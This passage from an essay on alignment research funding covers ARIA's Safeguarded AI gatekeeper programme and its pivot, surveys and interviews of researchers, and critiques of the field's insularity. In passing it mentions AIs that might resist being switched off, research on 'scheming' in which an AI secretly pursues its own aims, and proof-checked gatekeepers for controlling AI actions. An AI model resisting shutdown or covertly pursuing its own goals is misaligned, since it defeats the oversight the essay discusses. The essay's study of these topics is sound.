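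### Proofs about a model of the world

Britain's other large programme started with a much stranger proposal. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that Parliament created to fund risky research, and it has put £59 million behind Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to show that people could use powerful AI in important settings with a mathematical guarantee of safety. In its original form the plan went roughly as follows:

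1. People and AI systems write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, including what they are unsure about.
2. People specify what counts as harm and how much risk of it they will accept.
3. An AI proposes a way to run the grid, together with a proof that the risk stays within the limit.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and a "gatekeeper" lets the AI act only if the proof is valid.

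The people in charge don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. If they want the chance of a blackout to be at most 1%, the AI could look for a danger score, calculated from the state of the grid, that meets three conditions. The score is never negative and is at least 1 in any blackout. It starts at 0.01. Whatever state the grid is in, the next step never raises the score on average.

If all three conditions hold, the chance of ever having a blackout is at most 1%. If it were 5%, the average score would have to reach at least 0.05, which is impossible because it starts at 0.01 and never rises. Finding a suitable score for a real grid could be extremely difficult, but checking one can be much easier, so the AI is used to find it.

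The guarantee applies only to the model. If the modellers left out a type of equipment failure, that failure could still cause a blackout even if the proof is correct. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann accepts that as AI does more of the proving, people's trust has to rest on the specifications and assumptions. Writing these is already hard for a power grid, and for an AI that advises anyone on any subject, it might be harder than the alignment problem they were supposed to solve.

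ARIA funded a lot of abstract mathematics for the first step. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 theory projects, many of them in category theory, which studies how mathematical structures fit together. Most of the project leaders work at universities, but ARIA also supported independent researchers. One had a project called "Philosophical Applied Category Theory", a title that would probably not reassure a nervous minister. The programme also paid for some of Vanessa Kosoy's work.

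ARIA also asked for practical applications that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, in areas such as energy, transport and clinical trials. One team, led by people from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of those chains. This is useful preparation, but it doesn't yet demonstrate an AI working safely behind a gatekeeper.

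### Why Safeguarded AI changed direction

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple said in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading AI models had repeatedly been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary models would soon have most of the abilities that a specialised team was supposed to develop. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably choose none of them. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, which Dalrymple hadn't realised he could do. He quickly agreed, as did the chief executive.

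The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead, so the more conventional part of the programme lost its money to the more abstract part. Legibility pressure predicts the opposite, and the change fits the rival explanation that technology determines which agendas survive.

A later change by ARIA is harder to interpret. It dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and made cybersecurity its main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original projects were meant to show a safer way to give people access to powerful AI. That depended partly on the most dangerous models not being openly available, which ARIA no longer believed would be the case. Ammann adds that an early international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

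Governments can also easily see the point of cybersecurity work, and it gives faster feedback, which Dalrymple cited as one of his reasons. ARIA had good evidence that the approach could work, too. An earlier DARPA programme had used formal proofs to protect software, including a helicopter's, and the software held up when experts tried to break in. Kathleen Fisher, who had led that programme, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple gave the interview. Her arrival may have made cybersecurity more attractive, but Dalrymple's technical reasons would probably have been enough on their own.

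Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme in 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. By December, ARIA was inviting applications from teams that would build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and outside specialists attack each finished system. ARIA may fund nobody in a given round. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

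| Scheme | Money on offer | Terms for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| UK Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 per project | Monthly payment after milestone reports |
| Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million per project | Expert review of the plan, the budget and how the work would help |
| Safeguarded AI, cancelled machine-learning call | £18 million for one organisation | Technical milestones and light quarterly reports |
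| Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity call | A small number of awards | Eight-week cycles and outside attempts to break each system |

The mathematics has survived all this better than the original reason for doing it. Dalrymple had hoped to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Proving that a firewall has no exploitable bugs would help protect a water system from an attack by a person using an AI or by an AI acting alone, but it wouldn't make any AI better behaved. The agenda looks healthy if one counts grants and papers in category theory, but it is much more modest as alignment research.

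### What made theory acceptable

ARIA probably benefited from not using ordinary peer review, since its directors can back an idea that a committee might reject and can change course after a couple of conversations. But this can't be the general explanation, because expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the Alignment Project's shortlisted proposals, and the NSF accepted proofs under its usual review system.

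Links to established disciplines are a better candidate, since all three programmes had them. The Alignment Project organised its questions by discipline so that an economist or a complexity theorist could go straight to the relevant ones. UK AISI also recruited advisers with reputations outside alignment, including Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded the theory of interactive proofs. She called approaches that seek provable guarantees "absolutely fundamental". Officials can cite her support when asked why the government is funding this work.

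Working in an established discipline isn't enough by itself, though. MIRI's 2016 papers were based on logic and probability theory, and most of the reviewers were still unimpressed. The researchers' existing reputation in the discipline may matter more. A Yale professor who takes up alignment already has the reputation that an alignment researcher moving into economics would have to earn. If so, governments may be quite open to strange questions and still fund few of the people who first asked them. ARIA's grants to independent researchers are an exception, but most of its theory money seems to have gone through universities.

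The programme leaders were probably just as important. Irving and Dalrymple both had technical backgrounds and strong views about which theory was worth trying, so neither had to judge applicants by how respectable they looked. ARIA also funds only work that is unlikely to happen without it, and Irving's team chose subjects that it thought the field underrated. Funders looking for neglected work have a reason to prefer agendas that other funders find hard to judge.

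The two British programmes are not independent successes, because ARIA helped pay for the Alignment Project and both belong to the same small network of people in one country. With so few cases, nobody can separate the leaders' effect from that of the disciplines they drew on. The institute's next academic grants should provide some evidence, because Irving will no longer be there to argue for theory.

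## Surveys, interviews and first-hand accounts

Somebody has to ask researchers which projects they never proposed because they expected a funder to turn them down, since a list of grants can't show this. The researchers may have reasons to slant their answers and may not fully know their own motives.

### What alignment researchers rank highest

In early 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, perhaps a quarter of the technical field at the time. It recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong. *Survey for alignment researchers* promised a short, anonymous form, and AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent.

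In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report that respondents rated evals and interpretability the most promising kinds of research, followed by methods for training and editing existing models, then getting AI to solve alignment, with theory last. Respondents generally didn't think that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well.

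Berg and his co-authors suspect that researchers prefer evals and interpretability because they can make more "direct, tangible, measurable, and prestigious progress" there in the short term. This is very close to the legibility claim, but it's a guess that the published results don't test. The company also has a stake in the answer, because it likes neglected approaches and thinks its own would probably fall into the unpopular theory category. A respondent could easily believe that the field is failing and that evals are still the best option available.

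The survey also offers a modest test of whether many researchers privately favour theory but keep quiet for the sake of their careers. Respondents gave their own views and then predicted those of the alignment community. If theory had a large hidden following, respondents should have rated it higher on the anonymous form than they expected others to, but their predictions about research directions were accurate. The method can detect gaps between actual and predicted views, because the same people wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years. So most respondents probably weren't silently favouring theory. People who preferred it may already have left the field, though, or come to believe sincerely in the work the field rewards.

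Another result goes slightly against the guess about short-term progress. The form included questions about whether people would rather have a smaller sum of money now or a larger one later. If impatience were driving researchers away from theory, the impatient ones should have liked it least, but they liked it a little more than the others. The correlation was 0.19, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation. Berg and colleagues looked at a great many traits and opinions, so a correlation this small could well be chance.

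The sample is a bigger worry than the arithmetic. Most respondents were under 30. One reader on LessWrong guessed that the form had mainly attracted junior people with time to spare, and the company replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Eighteen percent said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. But neither MIRI, which still had its agent foundations team, nor the Alignment Research Center appears among the employers that respondents named. Some respondents didn't name an employer, and adding ten theorists probably wouldn't have changed the ranking, but the survey is still weak evidence of how theorists saw their own prospects.

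Respondents could also write about what the field neglects and why. The company used a language model to summarize their answers, then picked out the points it found most important. These points included worries that the field rewards good communication over real research progress and that a few thought leaders have too much influence. The company didn't report how many people raised either worry. The published results also don't cover whether anyone had dropped or reshaped a project to please a funder. That question matters most here, and it could have been asked on an anonymous form.

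The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) spoke to 17 safety experts and met more opposition to the standard views than expected. The interviewer thought the field was more divided on important questions than outsiders might infer. A funder who relies on the field's apparent consensus could therefore be following the views of its most visible members.

### Krueger's twelve years of arguing

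David Krueger, now a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, started a master's degree there in 2013, largely because he worried that AI could cause human extinction. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a 2026 series of posts, he describes how other AI researchers responded to people who shared his worry.

| Period | Reaction from other AI researchers | What Krueger thinks prompted it |
|---|---|---|
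| From 2013 | Mockery and accusations of "fear-mongering" | Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made researchers feel they had to defend their field |
| Around 2016 | Polite lack of interest | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the first safety workshop at a top machine-learning conference |
| From 2020 | Growing interest in alignment, but mostly not in extinction | Alignment methods made language models more useful |
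| 2021–2022 | Some established researchers told him they were seriously worried | The models' rapidly improving abilities |

Krueger says the version of AI safety that entered mainstream machine learning was "sanitized" and "x-risk-free," meaning that it left out existential risk. He says that even in the 2020s, researchers who were worried about extinction would drop hints first to see how a colleague reacted. He also told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the subject had been taboo for most of his time in the field and that researchers "feared for their careers" if they raised it. The DeepMind employee who recalled the company's rule against discussing existential risk in public described a similar taboo.

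The most useful evidence in the series is an email Krueger wrote at the time, because hindsight can't have shaped it. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter on AI and a document setting out research priorities. Yoshua Bengio, then one of Krueger's supervisors, sent his research group an article criticising the letter. Krueger replied that the priorities document didn't convey enough urgency, which was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". He was guessing at other people's motives, but he also pointed out that the document did discuss AIs that might resist being switched off, so the institute seems to have kept the worry and made it less prominent.

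Krueger's email started a discussion with 66 replies, 21 of them his own and 11 from Bengio. Bengio thought such fears came from reading too much science fiction, but he was evidently willing to argue about them at length with his student. Krueger later became a professor, so the disapproval was unpleasant but didn't end his career. Somebody who left the field because of such disapproval would be much less likely to publish a memoir about AI research.

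Krueger's account is better evidence of a taboo on discussing extinction than of which agendas survived, because a student could run the same experiments without mentioning extinction. It also gives a good deal of support to one of the rival explanations, since he thinks other researchers eventually took up alignment because it had practical uses in language models, and not out of curiosity or fear.

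When he took Geoffrey Hinton's online course in late 2012, deep learning itself was still a fringe topic that only a handful of groups worked on. But Hinton's team had just won the leading image-recognition competition with an unprecedented improvement on earlier systems. A result like that can win people over to an unfashionable agenda, but a theory about AIs that don't exist yet can't be tested in a competition.

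### What embarrasses whom

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about the possibility that AI will take over AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Because Krueger is a co-author, the study isn't independent support for his memoir. The interviewers invited 182 people, and those who found the subject silly were probably less likely to accept.

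A research scientist at a leading AI company said that managers there encouraged discussion of such scenarios, but that academics felt they couldn't talk about them for fear of losing funding. This evidence about universities is second-hand, but a doctoral student gave a more direct account, saying that anyone who raised the subject in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One professor blamed a culture in which people have to criticise an idea to seem to know enough about it.

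More sceptical participants pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what AI will do. The same prediction can embarrass a university researcher and help a company raise money. Field and colleagues also heard that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. That would produce much of the difference in opinion between the two groups even if academics did not worry about grants.

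Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who remembers an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searching research papers for unflattering implications. In the employee's account, most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start, because nobody wants to spend months on work they may not be able to publish.

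This is unusually direct testimony that researchers choose projects with a nervous audience in mind. It comes from one anonymous person who no longer works there, so it can't show how often this happened. It also describes a problem of fit, whereas conceptual researchers usually complain that their work is hard to evaluate.

### A field that answers to its own donors

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied the AI safety community, which seemed to depend more on its own donors than on approval from the rest of science. Their 2024 paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research and prize competitions. They argue that effective altruism, longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future) and the study of existential risk have given the field shared values and its own ways of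 producing knowledge.

The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, finds the forums, decides to work on risks from AI and joins a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on those forums. By then the network that recruited her has also taught her what good safety research looks like. Prizes can work similarly, because whoever sets the question and picks the winner decides what counts as a good answer.

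In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said the AI safety community wasn't very big when she and her colleagues began in 2022, but it had plenty of money from sympathetic foundations and technology billionaires. People posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's posts.

According to Ahmed, many grantmakers belonged to the same community as the people they funded, although the usual complaint about legibility treats them as outsiders. This would help explain how MIRI kept going for years while most AI professors ignored it, and would also mean that some of the pressure to conform came from inside that community. A researcher who doubted the donors' basic assumptions might have found the donors as hard to please as any university department.

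Ahmed's group started with the grantees of the FTX Future Fund, an effective altruist donor, so it was likely to find people with ties to effective altruism. Her account also fits some funders badly. Open Philanthropy, for example, sent MIRI's papers to outside academics in 2016 and gave weight to what machine-learning researchers thought. Ahmed isn't a neutral observer, either. She told the podcast's hosts that established institutions "so quickly fell for this hype".

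The special issue of *First Monday* in which the paper appeared also questions whether academic approval is a neutral standard. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors' view that a small group of wealthy industrialists appears to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, researchers who seek academic respectability are partly seeking the AI industry's approval.

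### Too little academic discipline

Some critics think alignment researchers have worried too little about outsiders. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a field where people can find training, money and readers without leaving their community. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Funders, nonprofit researchers and company staff are often friends, former colleagues or partners. Critics worry that a few ideas come to dominate because people in the field keep hearing them from each other.

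Interpretability reportedly did well partly because outsiders could check its early findings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the recent enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability "misguided" and blames it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language processing have complained that newcomers ignore their conferences and then rediscover existing methods. Another group of researchers compares work on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They fear that a close-knit group who expect to find rogue AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

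Research groups can become insular because research is hard to judge. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that he had to vet strangers from scratch, while taking someone he already knew was much easier. Small groups with little time tend to favor people they know, just as foundations without specialists rely on prestige, and both habits put unknown people with good ideas at a disadvantage.

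In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. They said they already worked with the people they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. The list didn't include rejection by hostile reviewers, which counts a little against the idea that respectable venues were shutting them out, though not knowing how to write the papers is partly a problem of fitting the conferences' conventions.

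Defenders of the field's publishing habits reply that peer review is too slow and often poor. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the current pace of AI. Reviewers work unpaid, and some hand the job to ChatGPT.

Alignment researchers whose critics advise them to work in academia can also object to what universities reward. They would usually join machine learning, where experiments are quick, competition is fierce, and a student with nothing to publish after two years is in trouble. A biologist, by contrast, may spend a whole doctorate getting one publishable result. The pressure to publish early would weed out some bad ideas, but it would also make a five-year theoretical project very hard to justify.

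Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, agrees that the usual incentives for novelty and fast publication suit safety badly, because they reward better average performance. A method that works 99.9% of the time may make an excellent paper, even though safety depends on the other 0.1%. He would require stricter evidence than ordinary academic work does, as aviation and nuclear power do.

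Navaie also checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations or remaining risks. He judged all the papers himself, and a larger study with a second judge is under way. The ten papers were about training on human feedback, safety testing, interpretability and robustness, which are among the most conventional parts of the field, so looking like normal science evidently hadn't been enough to get them an independent check.

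### Who has reason to say what

Researchers who lose funding have a reason to blame appearances, while those who keep it have a reason to credit merit, and both may be sincere. An applicant knows all the thought that went into a proposal but sees only a short rejection. A researcher whose agenda has grown can take years of praise and promotions as proof that it deserved to grow.

Suppose funders reject 100 proposals, 20 because of how they look and 80 because the ideas are weak. If 90% of the applicants in the first group and half of those in the second blame appearances, 58 people will complain, and 18 of them will be right. If the funders had rejected all 100 for weak ideas, 50 people would still complain, so someone who counted the complaints could hardly tell the two situations apart.

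People who want quite different things make similar complaints. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of expert opinion, argues that funders have neglected research on how people interact with AI. It says methods that the field's leading figures don't use or value will struggle "regardless of their epistemic merit". Its examples of funds aimed mainly at technical work include the Alignment Project, although that fund did invite proposals from cognitive science. Theorists say much the same about theory, and AE Studio says it about neglected approaches in general, but funders can't put all of these first.

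The study also cites cost, which has little to do with respectability. A computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a careful experiment with human participants can cost hundreds of thousands. Universities have long experience of judging research on people, so cost can hold this work back even when it isn't hard to evaluate. But cost can't explain why theory gets so little support, because theory is cheap.

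Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight than complaints, but they support different explanations. Rohin Shah admitted that some of his work at DeepMind was meant to make alignment credible, which supports the view that outside opinion affects which projects people choose. An early agent foundations contributor's doubt that the field had much to do with aligning present-day AIs is evidence that this losing agenda had less to offer than its admirers hoped.

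Nearly everyone in these surveys and interviews was still working on AI or following it closely. AE Studio's respondents had to be reading LessWrong during the weeks its survey was open, so a theorist who took a software job in 2019 after two rejections would probably never have seen it.
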